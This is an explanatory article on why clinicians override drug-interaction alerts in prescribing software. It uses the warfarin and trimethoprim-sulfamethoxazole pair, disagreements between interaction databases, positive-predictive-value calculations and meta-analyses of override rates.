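# Drug-interaction alert overrides in clinical decision support

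## How a drug-interaction alert works and what counts as an override

A drug-interaction alert is a warning that prescribing software shows when a clinician orders a drug that may interact with another drug the patient takes. It is a type of clinical decision support system (CDSS), software that compares patient data with stored medical knowledge and gives advice or warnings. Most of these alerts let the clinician cancel the order, change it or keep it despite the warning. Keeping it is an override. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) cites studies of routine practice in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 100% of medication alerts.

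Drug-interaction alerts arrived with electronic ordering. Computerized provider order entry (CPOE) replaced handwritten and spoken orders with typed ones, and once a hospital had its orders in a database, a computer could check them against each other. El Camino Hospital in California had the first successful system in the early 1970s, but wide adoption took decades and some government pressure. Massachusetts passed a law making order entry a condition of hospital licensure by 2012. Belgium introduced financial incentives for integrated electronic records in 2016, with criteria that promote interaction checking, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022). The researchers' own hospital, the 1,995-bed University Hospitals Leuven, had already switched on its interaction alerts in April 2009.

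### Warfarin and an antibiotic

A drug-drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or toxicity of another. Warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are a useful example because the danger of combining them is well documented, but doctors still have reasons to prescribe them together.

Warfarin prevents blood clots by blocking an enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the body needs to make four of its clotting factors. The safe dose range is narrow. A patient may have a stroke on too little warfarin or bleed on too much, so patients have regular blood tests of their international normalized ratio, or INR. A higher INR means slower clotting, and a common target range is 2 to 3.

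The antibiotic probably raises the INR in two ways (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Warfarin and Antibiotics*). It disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, so less vitamin K is available. It also inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so the same daily dose builds up to a higher level in the blood.

The studies that Vega and colleagues collect associate this interaction with a roughly two- to fivefold increase in serious bleeding, depending on the population and the comparison. The infection, rather than the antibiotic, might be causing the bleeding. Fischer and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by comparing older warfarin patients on this antibiotic with others on amoxicillin or ampicillin. The odds of a bleed in the upper digestive tract were still 2.8 times as high. All of these are relative figures from observational studies, so a doctor can't tell from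 them how many patients in a hundred will bleed.

The timing is more useful to the prescriber. In a study by Schelleman and colleagues, which Vega and colleagues also summarise, the odds of a hospital stay for gastrointestinal bleeding were 1.46 times as high in the first 5 days after the antibiotic, 2.54 times as high on days 6 to 10, and 2.04 times as high on days 11 to 15. By days 16 to 20 there was no clear increase. Because the risk builds over days, a clinician has time to catch a rising INR with a blood test.

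Sometimes a patient needs both warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Stopping warfarin can be risky for a person with an artificial heart valve, and the same person may need trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to treat *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a serious lung infection, or a severe urinary infection from bacteria that other antibiotics may not kill.

Official advice on the combination is inconsistent. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for intravenous Bactrim, a brand of this antibiotic, generally advises against use with drugs that CYP2C9 breaks down, including warfarin. But the warfarin entry in the same document, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised in February 2025), recommends only monitoring clotting time and INR. Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, an undated decision table for this pair, tell clinicians to look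 for another antibiotic first. If none is suitable, they recommend cutting the warfarin dose by 10 to 25% in advance and checking the INR more often, with extra caution in patients over 65. *Appendix 2*, a general guide to warfarin interactions from Queensland Health in Australia, instead advises clinicians to leave the dose unchanged at first, recheck the INR 48 to 72 hours after starting or stopping any medicine, and adjust the dose only then.

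These experts disagree about when to change the dose, but they all accept that some patients will take both drugs and will need blood tests.

### From order to alert

When a doctor enters an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other current medicines. The same check runs if the patient is already on the antibiotic and the doctor adds warfarin, or if the doctor orders the two together.

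Hospitals have to choose a definition of "current." The Leuven system covers the seven days before and after the prescription, so two drugs within that window will set off an alert even if the patient never takes them at the same time.

The software then looks the pair up in its knowledge base, a list of interacting drug pairs with a severity rating and some advice for each. Hospitals rarely write this list from scratch. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe the one at Partners HealthCare, a hospital and clinic network in Boston. The network took its approximately 5,000 active rules from commercial suppliers, had a committee review and approve them, and revised the list over the years to reduce false alarms. According to Horn and Hansten, in *Warfarin prescribed despite potentially serious interactions with other medications*, virtually every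 interaction-checking system includes the warfarin pair, and prescribers usually go ahead with the combination anyway.

When two drugs match an interaction in the knowledge base, the pair's severity rating determines whether the doctor sees a warning and what kind. Each hospital partly decides that rating itself. Leuven buys a Belgian database that grades interactions from 1 (most severe) to 8. A working group of physicians and pharmacists reviews the interactions in grades 1 to 3 and sorts them into "very severe", "severe" and "other", while grades 4 to 8 go straight into "other". Another hospital with the same database could sort the interactions differently, and its doctors would then get different alerts for the same prescriptions.

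Alerts differ mainly in how much work it takes to get past them:

| Type of alert | What the clinician must do to continue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interruptive | Nothing; the information sits on the screen | Leuven's "other" group, in a ribbon bar; Level 3 at Partners |
| Interruptive | Respond to the alert, sometimes with a reason | Leuven's "very severe" group; Level 2 at Partners |
| Nearly hard stop | Take an extra step outside the normal routine, such as calling the pharmacy | A later trial's alert for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
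| Hard stop | Give up one of the two drugs | Level 1 at Partners, for life-threatening interactions |

The boundaries between alert types are less clear than they look in the table. To get past a "very severe" alert in Leuven, a doctor has to type a reason in free text and confirm it with a password. This takes much more effort than a click, but the alert still counts as interruptive because no one else has to be involved. The literature also uses "hard stop" loosely. The trade outlet HealthExec applied the term to the warfarin trial's alert, which displayed a message that the system could not process the order, but "nearly hard" is more accurate because clinicians could get past it in two ways. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could enter prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic, or skip the ordering system and phone the pharmacist.

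At Partners, the warfarin pair produced a Level 2 alert. The doctor saw a recommendation with a link to a longer text about the interaction, and could cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor had to pick a reason from a list: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other". The doctor could also order a follow-up blood test at that point. Doctors who chose "other" were supposed to type an explanation. In the sample of 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues examined, doctors chose "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of them.

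The order may then reach a pharmacist, who can check the doctor's decision. In Leuven, pharmacists review overrides of "very severe" alerts, including the typed reasons, every day except Sunday. If the interaction looks clinically relevant, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the patient's record, and also phones the doctor if the risk could be severe. The whole service, which also screens for other prescribing problems, takes half of one full-time post. Once a pharmacist has reviewed an override, the service mutes that alert for the patient for 14 days.

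### What an override does and doesn't mean

Bittmann and colleagues give the definitions that most of the debate relies on. A clinician accepts an alert by changing or cancelling the order so that the alert no longer applies, and overrides it by continuing with the order unchanged.

Under these definitions, two doctors can respond very differently to the warfarin alert and both be counted as overriding it. One clicks through without reading it and gives it no further thought. The other reads it, finds that no other antibiotic will do, lowers the warfarin dose by 15%, books extra INR tests and lets the antibiotic order stand. The second doctor has done what Malone and colleagues recommend, but her response still counts as an override because the antibiotic order went through unchanged and the patient is still on both drugs.

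Acceptance is also ambiguous. A third doctor might cancel the order and prescribe levofloxacin instead, which counts as accepting the alert. Malone and colleagues list levofloxacin as a lower-risk antibiotic with warfarin but still advise extra INR checks. Vega and colleagues describe a report on four long-term warfarin patients who took levofloxacin. In three of them, the INR rose above the 2-to-3 range, to 3.5, 8.12 and 11.5. Four patients are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a doctor who accepts the alert and skips the blood tests can still leave the patient in danger.

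The click alone is weak evidence about the patient's care. Doctors who override an alert often say they will manage the risk some other way. In the Partners sample, they gave "will monitor" as the reason for 43.9% of overrides and "will adjust dose" for another 16.9%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study at a single hospital, the shares were 33.0% and 27.1%. The same two reasons are among the most common across the studies in a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

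Slight and colleagues checked whether the doctors kept those promises. After they excluded the overrides they judged inappropriate, a pharmacist read the patients' records for the remaining 338. A physician independently reviewed 80 of these, with excellent agreement between the two. Doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 cases, and the records showed that they did so in 43 (35.5%). They kept their promises to change the dose more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%). This meant adjusting the dose as the alert advised or, if the alert named no dose, monitoring the patient and adjusting if necessary.

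The standard for monitoring was lenient, at least for warfarin, because an INR test counted if the doctor ordered it within three weeks of the override. Queensland Health calls for that test within three days, and in the Schelleman study the extra bleeding had mostly subsided by the end of the third week. A patient could therefore count as monitored without having had a blood test during the period of increased risk.

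The 35.5% figure is uncertain for several reasons. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a network of 1,718 prescribers, and they may well be the least inclined to follow up. The figure also covers many drug pairs, with the warfarin pair making up only 14 of the 496 overrides. Some patients may have had their tests somewhere that didn't feed into the record. Even so, 43 of those 121 patients got the monitoring, and their overrides look the same in the log as those of the other 78. Someone has to check the patient's record to find out whether an override was followed by careful management or by no further attention to the problem.

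### A rule that hands over the decision

The basic rule behind a drug-interaction alert uses two drug names, some dates and a severity rating. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient on warfarin, the rule does not use the patient's latest INR or the reason for the warfarin. It also has no information about which antibiotics would work on the infection or whether a blood test is already scheduled. The doctor knows some of these things and can find out others, which is the argument for the usual arrangement, where a fixed rule detects the conflict and a person decides what to do about it.

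With a true hard stop, the people who wrote the rule have already made the decision for every patient. A nearly hard stop is similar, but it has a few built-in exceptions or lets the doctor call a pharmacist. With an ordinary interruptive alert, the rule's writers decide only when to interrupt and what to warn about. What happens next depends on whether the doctor has the time and information to judge the warning, and whether anyone follows up after the doctor responds.

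## Why most alerts do not fit the patient

An alert can describe an interaction accurately and still be of no use to the doctor. The basic rule for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole doesn't use INR results or test bookings, so it gives the same warning for a warfarin patient with an INR of 2.2 and blood tests booked for the next two weeks as for one with an INR of 4 and no tests booked.

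Researchers call two drugs ordered for the same patient a potential interaction if a reference source lists them as interacting. The interaction is clinically relevant if it could harm that patient, given their condition, doses and monitoring. Basic alerts respond to potential interactions, most of which are not clinically relevant.

### How a pair gets onto the list

Knowledge base editors work from published studies, case reports, pharmacology and the product labels that regulators approve. These sources differ a lot in how much they can prove. A controlled study can measure how much one drug raises the blood level of another. A case report describes one or a few patients who came to harm while taking both drugs, but it does not show how many others took them safely. Pharmacology lets editors predict interactions that nobody has observed. If one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another,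 the second drug should build up in the blood, and so should any other drug that depends on the same enzyme.

The British National Formulary (BNF), a prescribing reference used throughout the UK, labels the evidence for an interaction as "study", "anecdotal" or "theoretical". Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, extracted all 51,481 interacting pairs from the BNF and found an evidence label on only 31%. About 12% of all pairs had the "study" label, which also covers pairs where researchers had studied a different drug with the same mechanism. In Micromedex, a commercial US database, 8.7% of 65,446 pairs had the top grade, meaning that controlled studies have clearly established the interaction.

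Nobody could run trials on tens of thousands of drug pairs, so editors have to extrapolate. This makes lists grow quickly, because an editor who decides that ten drugs of one class interact with ten drugs of another adds a hundred pairs at once. France's official list, the *Thesaurus*, has many entries of this kind. Kontsioti and colleagues warn that drugs within a class can carry very different risks.

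Editors also rate each pair's severity. In the BNF, "severe" means that the result may be life-threatening or permanently damaging, "moderate" that it could cause considerable distress or partly incapacitate the patient, and "mild" that it is unlikely to trouble most people. These definitions do not account for how often the outcome happens, so a very rare death can outrank a common and unpleasant drop in blood pressure. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, a proposal by informaticians and interaction experts for what each entry should contain, lists seriousness and frequency of harm separately. The BNF's editors could supply neither for many pairs. Kontsioti and colleagues found that 65% of its pairs had "unknown" severity, the category for predicted interactions with too little evidence to guess the outcome.

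### What two drug names leave out

The missing details are often as simple as the dose or the time of day. Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, interacts with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and the usual precaution is to give no more than 20 mg of simvastatin. At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, the software warned about the pair even when the doctor had kept to that limit. It also warned about calcium with levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, even when the doctor had scheduled the two for different times of day to prevent the interaction. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*.

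The risk also depends on how long the patient takes the drugs. A single dose of ibuprofen is unlikely to harm a patient on the steroid prednisone, but a rule that checks only drug names triggers the same alert for one dose as for a month's supply. Some combinations are harmful only at certain ages. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, given with calcium, can harm newborns but not adults.

A laboratory result can also determine whether an alert is relevant to a patient. Doctors sometimes give warfarin with enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, because warfarin takes days to work. An Australian expert panel concluded that the extra bleeding risk from this pair was relevant only if the patient's INR was raised.

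### How far reference sources disagree

The panel's 379-bed teaching hospital was deciding which interaction alerts to switch on. *Evaluation of Clinical Relevance of Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts Prior to Implementation* (2018) describes how the staff tried two ways of choosing. They took all 78 patients discharged from seven specialties over two consecutive days and entered their medicines into a training copy of the prescribing software. Counting only interactions rated severe by MIMS, the software's own reference, they got 147 alerts from 45 different drug pairs. They then looked up the pairs in three other references: Stockley's Drug Interactions, Micromedex and YouScript.

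Only 8 of the 45 pairs had a severe rating from all four sources, and these 8 accounted for 15 of the 147 alerts. The pair that set off the most alerts was oxycodone with a combined oxycodone-naloxone product, and only MIMS rated it severe.

The researchers summarised the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

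α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The result was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.14.

That number probably understates how much the four sources agree. The sample included only pairs that MIMS had rated severe, so MIMS gave all 45 the same rating, and pairs that all four sources consider harmless were left out. With so little variation in the ratings, alpha can be close to zero even when raters agree fairly often. The plain count is easier to interpret. For 37 of the 45 pairs, all of which MIMS considers potentially life-threatening or permanently damaging, at least one other source did not put the pair in its severe group.

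The expert panel did much better, with at least four of its five members agreeing on 12 of 13 alerts after discussion. The two clinical pharmacologists, two senior pharmacists and a geriatrician reviewed the medical histories and drug charts of six of the patients, whose orders would have triggered the 13 different alerts. They gave their individual opinions before discussing them as a group. They wanted to keep nine of the 12 alerts, four of them only under stated conditions such as the raised INR, and to drop three.

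This doesn't prove that experts are more reliable than reference books, because the panel members talked to each other before the final count, the reference books' editors did not, and the sample was only 13 alerts. The researchers note that earlier panels, whose members rated alerts separately and without patient details, agreed much less. The patient details probably helped, since a pharmacist who knows the patient's INR can judge the severity of an interaction between warfarin and enoxaparin better than one who knows only the drug names.

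Larger studies have compared which drug pairs each source lists. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, compared products that hospitals buy for their alerts. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compared three databases in Switzerland. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates.

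| Comparison | Sources | Pairs listed by at least one | Listed by all three | Listed by only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 5.7% | 78.0% |
| Fung and colleagues | First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million | 5% | 79% |
| *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* | Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 13.2% | 63.8% |
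| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 9.4% | 69.9% |

(Fung and colleagues get into the millions because they count individual drug products, where the others count active ingredients.)

Some of the gap arises because Micromedex covers almost twice as many ingredients as the BNF or the Thesaurus, which include only medicines licensed in their own countries. But when Kontsioti and colleagues looked only at the 690 ingredients that all three sources cover, all three listed only 15.6% of the pairs, and more than half of the pairs appeared in just one source.

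Other studies report much higher agreement, usually because they include drug pairs that neither source lists as interacting. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compared Drugs.com with WebMD on 19,652 drug pairs and found the same rating for 77.2% of them. For nine in ten of those matching pairs, the rating was "no interaction found". The ratings match for only 24% of the about 5,900 pairs that at least one site lists as interacting.

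The sources also disagree about pairs they all list. Shareef and colleagues give the example of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with the anticoagulant dabigatran. Micromedex rates the interaction major and advises against the combination, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com rate it minor and recommend no action. For the 107 pairs that all three list, Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for management advice. Some of this disagreement may be verbal, because the researchers had to fit different wordings into five categories of advice. A doctor could take "use with caution" and "monitor" to mean the same thing, but not "avoid" and "no action".

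Commercial products agree much more on the most dangerous pairs. The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology sponsored a list of highly significant interactions. When Fung and colleagues ran the list against a set of real prescriptions, each product covered at least 99.8% of the alerts it would generate. On the same prescriptions, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. First DataBank's 25 alerts included practically all of the listed interactions, so at least 120 of Micromedex's 145 must concern pairs that aren't on the list. A hospital that chooses Micromedex over First DataBank could therefore give its doctors nearly six times as many alerts, with almost the same coverage of the listed interactions.

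### Positive predictive value

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV. "Correct" needs a stated standard, such as clinical relevance or actual harm. PPV depends on three other quantities. Sensitivity is the share of relevant interactions that set off an alert, specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that stay silent, and prevalence is the share of all checked pairs that are relevant. Together they give:

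PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of checked pairs that produce a correct alert. The denominator adds the false alerts.

The following values are invented. Suppose software checks 10,000 drug pairs, of which 1%, or 100, are relevant to the patient. With a sensitivity of 95%, it alerts on 95 of the relevant pairs. With a specificity of 90%, it gives no alert on 8,910 of the 9,900 irrelevant pairs and a false alarm on the other 990. Doctors then see 1,085 alerts, of which 95 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 8.8%.

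| Invented scenario, 10,000 pairs | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 1%, sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 990 | 9.2% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 95 | 99 | 49.0% |
| Prevalence raised to 10% | 950 | 900 | 51.4% |

When relevant interactions are rare, nearly all alerts come from the many irrelevant drug pairs, so most of the alerts a doctor sees can be wrong even if the rule looks accurate. Detecting every relevant interaction barely improves the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are relevant. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of irrelevant pairs raises it to about one in two.

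### An alert for every listed pair

To calculate a real PPV, researchers need to know what happens to patients when prescribers see no alerts. Three public hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, provided that data. They were the control group in a larger study of interaction alerts and moved from paper to electronic drug charts without turning the alerts on.

Five pharmacists reviewed a random sample of 1,186 admissions from before and after the change. They checked every patient's medicines against Stockley's and counted each moderate or severe interaction between drugs ordered on the same day. For each one, they judged from the patient's record whether harm was possible or likely. Before starting, they had to reach a set level of agreement on test cases. If they found signs that an interaction had harmed a patient, two physicians specialising in clinical pharmacology independently assessed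 how plausible the link was and how severe the harm was.

The pharmacists found 15,860 potential interactions and judged 4,285 of them clinically relevant. They found at least one potential interaction in 70.1% of admissions and at least one relevant interaction in 42.6%. The physicians thought an interaction had probably or certainly harmed 11 of the 1,170 patients (0.9%).

If the hospitals had switched on an alert for each of those potential interactions, every relevant pair would have triggered an alert (sensitivity 100%), and so would every irrelevant pair (specificity 0%). The share of alerts that were relevant would then equal the prevalence of relevant interactions among the listed pairs, which was 27.0% (4,285 ÷ 15,860). Roughly three of every four alerts would be irrelevant to the patient.

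The PPV for harm is far lower. The physicians linked 76 of the interactions to probable or certain harm, which gives 76 ÷ 15,860, or 0.48% (about one alert in 209).

These calculations assume that the software uses the same list as the pharmacists, shows one alert per interaction, and never repeats or suppresses one. They also assume that the pharmacists and physicians judged correctly. The definition of harm makes a difference as well:

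| Standard for a correct alert | Interactions | PPV | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant | 4,285 | 27.0% | – |
| Possible, probable or certain harm | 128 | 0.81% | 27 |
| Probable or certain harm | 76 | 0.48% | 11 |
| Certain harm | 24 | 0.15% | 3 |

In almost a third of the relevant interactions, the patient didn't receive both drugs close enough together for them to interact. Even when the patient did, only 2.6% of interactions (76 of 2,904) led to probable or certain harm. But harm is a strict standard for judging an alert. If a doctor already knows about an interaction and orders the right blood test, the patient may stay well, and the alert would count as false even though the danger was real.

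The review probably missed some harm too. The pharmacists could only find what the hospital had recorded, which wouldn't include a bleed after discharge. They left out intensive care, and nearly two-thirds of the patients were under 65. Santos, Macieira and colleagues (2020) pooled observational studies in *Prevalence of clinically manifested drug interactions in hospitalized patients* and got a much higher figure. It was 9.2% of patients (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 19.7%), according to *Drug Interactions* (2021), a training text from the American College of Clinical Pharmacy. Individual studies ranged from 1.2% in internal medicine patients to 64% in intensive care patients, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. But even if ten times as many interactions had caused harm in New South Wales, about 95 of every 100 alerts would still not have been followed by harm.

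Relevant interactions look more common when counted by admission. Of the 831 admissions with at least one potential interaction, 505 (61%) had at least one that was relevant. Most patients whose orders set off alerts therefore have something worth a doctor's attention, but it is mixed in with many warnings that aren't. The average admission had 13 potential interactions.

The number of drug pairs rises much faster than the number of drugs. A patient on *n* drugs has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to check, so 5 drugs make 10 pairs and 15 drugs make 105. Several drugs with the same side effect can also produce many alerts about one problem. The 76 harmful interactions in New South Wales occurred in 11 patients, an average of about seven each.

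The pharmacists also recorded their reasons for each judgment. Dose was the most common reason for dismissing an interaction, at 29.7% of the irrelevant interactions, and route of administration accounted for 10.1%. Among the relevant interactions, the most common reason was that the patient took yet another drug with the same effect, at 55.3%. Poor kidney or liver function was the next most common reason among the patient's own characteristics, at 19.6%. A rule about two drugs therefore warns about harmless doses and overlooks when a third or fourth drug makes the pair dangerous.

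### Correct but irrelevant

An irrelevant alert might come from a mistake in the knowledge base or from correct information that doesn't apply to the patient. Bauer and colleagues distinguished between these causes at a hospital in Erlangen. The hospital had already customised its software, Meona, and switched off 12 of its 19 types of check. For 160 patients in the first days of their stay, the software still generated 1,799 alerts, just over half of them about drug interactions.

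Pharmacists assessed 647 of these: all 609 that Meona rated severe, plus 38 warnings about duplicate prescriptions. Two pharmacists judged each alert independently and brought in a third if they couldn't agree. They first checked whether the content was correct according to product labels and medical databases, then whether the alert mattered for the patient.

The content was correct in 535 of the 647 alerts (82.7%). Only 105 of those were relevant to the patient, or 16.2% of all 647 alerts, which is the positive predictive value for relevance.

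In 28 of the incorrect alerts, the software warned that products with very small amounts of potassium, such as a laxative powder, might raise potassium dangerously when taken with certain heart and blood pressure drugs. Fixing such mistakes is worthwhile, but removing all 112 incorrect alerts at Erlangen and keeping everything else would raise the PPV only from 16.2% to 19.6%. The other 430 irrelevant alerts were factually correct, so preventing them would have required more information about the patient, not a better reference book.

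The pharmacists' idea of relevance is somewhat debatable. They dismissed a warning about candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs that can raise potassium, if the patient's potassium was normal. But potassium can take days to rise, so a normal result early in a hospital stay doesn't guarantee a normal one a week later. The pharmacists saw each patient's alerts at a single moment, and nobody systematically measured how well they agreed with each other. The share of correct alerts judged relevant also ranged from 9.1% to 40.9% across the four departments.

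The Erlangen figure is lower than the 27% from New South Wales, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Erlangen study included warnings about kidney function, allergies and duplicates, and its pharmacists counted an alert as relevant only if it called for immediate action. The New South Wales study counted an alert as relevant if harm was possible.

During their rounds, the Erlangen pharmacists also made 158 recommendations without an alert, compared with 86 prompted by one. Half of the recommendations made without an alert concerned the choice of drugs, and a typical case was a patient who needed a drug that nobody had prescribed. A list of interacting pairs can't detect a missing drug, so doctors can get too many alerts and still not be warned about many of the problems in their prescriptions.

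### Why vendors list so much

One explanation for the long lists is that a vendor has more to lose by leaving out an interaction than by including a trivial one. If a patient dies from an interaction that the software didn't flag, the family's lawyers can cite the omission. But the vendor doesn't have to compensate the thousands of doctors who each lose a few seconds to an alert about a harmless interaction.

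As an invented example, suppose that leaving out a certain drug pair exposes a vendor to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $5 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $50. Including the pair costs the vendor almost nothing, so the vendor includes it. If the alert then appears 10,000 times and takes five seconds to dismiss each time, clinicians spend about 14 hours on it, which the vendor's calculation leaves out. Hospitals pay for those hours, but according to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, their informatics leaders often have little or no control over the logic of a commercial vendor's rules.

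Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial vendors may list too many interactions to reduce their legal risk, but they don't test the idea. Their figures allow a rough test, because Micromedex is commercial, while professional bodies maintain the BNF and a regulator maintains the Thesaurus. If fear of lawsuits explains the long lists, Micromedex should have the most extra pairs.

It has the longest list overall mainly because it covers more drugs. Among the ingredients that all three cover, 33.7% of the pairs appear only in the BNF, compared with 12.9% only in Micromedex and 9.2% only in the Thesaurus. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

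Interaction databases differ widely in how many interactions they rate as serious, and vendors' fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to fully explain why. Among pairs that all three sources list, Micromedex puts 81.5% in its critical categories, compared with 52.3% for the Thesaurus and 43.4% for the BNF. A vendor worried about lawsuits might rate everything as serious. But Lexicomp is also a commercial product, and it rated only 15.9% of the 107 shared pairs that Shareef and colleagues examined as major, compared with 60.7% for Micromedex. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found an even larger relative difference between two other sources, with Stockley's rating 37.4% of its interactions severe and MediQ 0.9%.

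Commercial interaction lists also differ too much for a shared fear of lawsuits to explain their length. First DataBank, Multum and Micromedex all sell to American hospitals, yet one would produce 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions and another 145. Editorial policy must account for much of the difference. Scheife, Hines and colleagues note in *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence* that vendors, reference publishers and healthcare organisations use different methods to evaluate the evidence.

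So the legal explanation is plausible but weakly supported. A broader version may still be right, since any editor, commercial or public, would rather defend a needless warning than a missing one. Testing that would require records of why editors added or rejected particular drug pairs. For now, a hospital can't count on reducing irrelevant alerts by replacing a commercial list with a public one.

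## How often alerts are overridden

In two recent reviews of the research, every reported override rate was above 50%. It is hard to say whether a typical rate is 60% or 95%, because researchers have studied very different alerts and counted the responses in different ways. Even a careful doctor will override many alerts if about three in four are irrelevant to the patient, as the New South Wales figures suggest.

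### Pooled estimates

Felisberto and colleagues (2024), in *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, combined 16 studies and estimated that physicians override 90% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 85 to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated 79.8% (73.0 to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Only 25 of the 44 studies in their review reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. The review is a preprint from November 2025, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared.

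If the override rate is closer to the 80% estimate than the 90% one, doctors act on about two alerts in ten instead of one.

Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, collected 34 studies with override rates from 55% to 98% and did not pool them. They list the number of alerts and overrides for 29 of the studies. Averaging those 29 gives an override rate of 81% if every study counts equally and 90% if every alert does. The second figure is higher because the largest studies tend to have high rates. More than three-quarters of the 4 million alerts come from one study of ten US sites, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), where clinicians overrode 91%. The 81% and 90% averages resemble the two published estimates,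 but that may be a coincidence because those reviews used different sets of studies. The method of averaging alone can change the result by nine percentage points, even when doctors behave the same way.

Felisberto and colleagues also report an I² of 100%. This statistic estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance:

Q = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q × 100%

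Here *k* is the number of studies, *pᵢ* is the override rate in study *i*, and *p̄* is the weighted average. The weight *wᵢ* is larger for studies that measure their rate more precisely, usually those with more alerts. If all the studies had the same true rate, Q would be around *k* − 1 and I² would be close to zero.

Two Massachusetts studies listed by Villa Zapata and colleagues show how I² gets close to 100%. Clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts in one study and 90% of 15,632 in the other. With so many alerts, chance should shift either rate by less than one percentage point, but the rates differ by 30 points. For these two studies, Q is about 5,800 and I² is 99.98%.

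I² can be high even when studies report similar rates. Two studies with 100,000 alerts each and rates of 90% and 91% would have an I² of about 98%, although a hospital could treat those rates as the same. The range of results, 55% to 98%, is the better reason to distrust the average. Felisberto and colleagues' confidence interval of 85% to 95% describes the uncertainty about the average across studies, so a hospital with a measured rate of 60% is not necessarily doing anything unusual.

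### Nine months of prescriptions in three states

Isaac, Weissman and colleagues (2009), in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, studied 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania who all used the same electronic prescribing system. The clinicians worked in community practices and ordered 3.5 million prescriptions between January and September 2006, according to Hagland (2011), in *One-on-One with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center Researcher Thomas Isaac, M.D.* About 6.6% of their attempts to prescribe set off an alert, 233,537 in total. Almost all the alerts were for drug interactions, and the rest were for allergies. Clinicians accepted 9.2% of the interaction alerts and 23.0% of the allergy alerts.

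The system rated each interaction as high, moderate or low severity. O'Reilly (2009), in *Doctors override most e-Rx safety alerts*, gives the number of alerts at each level:

| Rated severity | Interaction alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| High | 143,943 | 10.4% |
| Moderate | 67,973 | 7.3% |
| Low | 17,747 | 7.1% |

Clinicians' acceptance rate was only about three percentage points higher for the most severe alerts than for the least severe. The difference is statistically significant, but with this many alerts even a trivial difference would be. Isaac told Hagland that he had expected doctors to accept the most severe alerts more often, and that they did, "but not by a lot".

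The table also shows that 63% of the interaction alerts had the highest rating, so the rating can't help a doctor much in picking out the dangerous ones.
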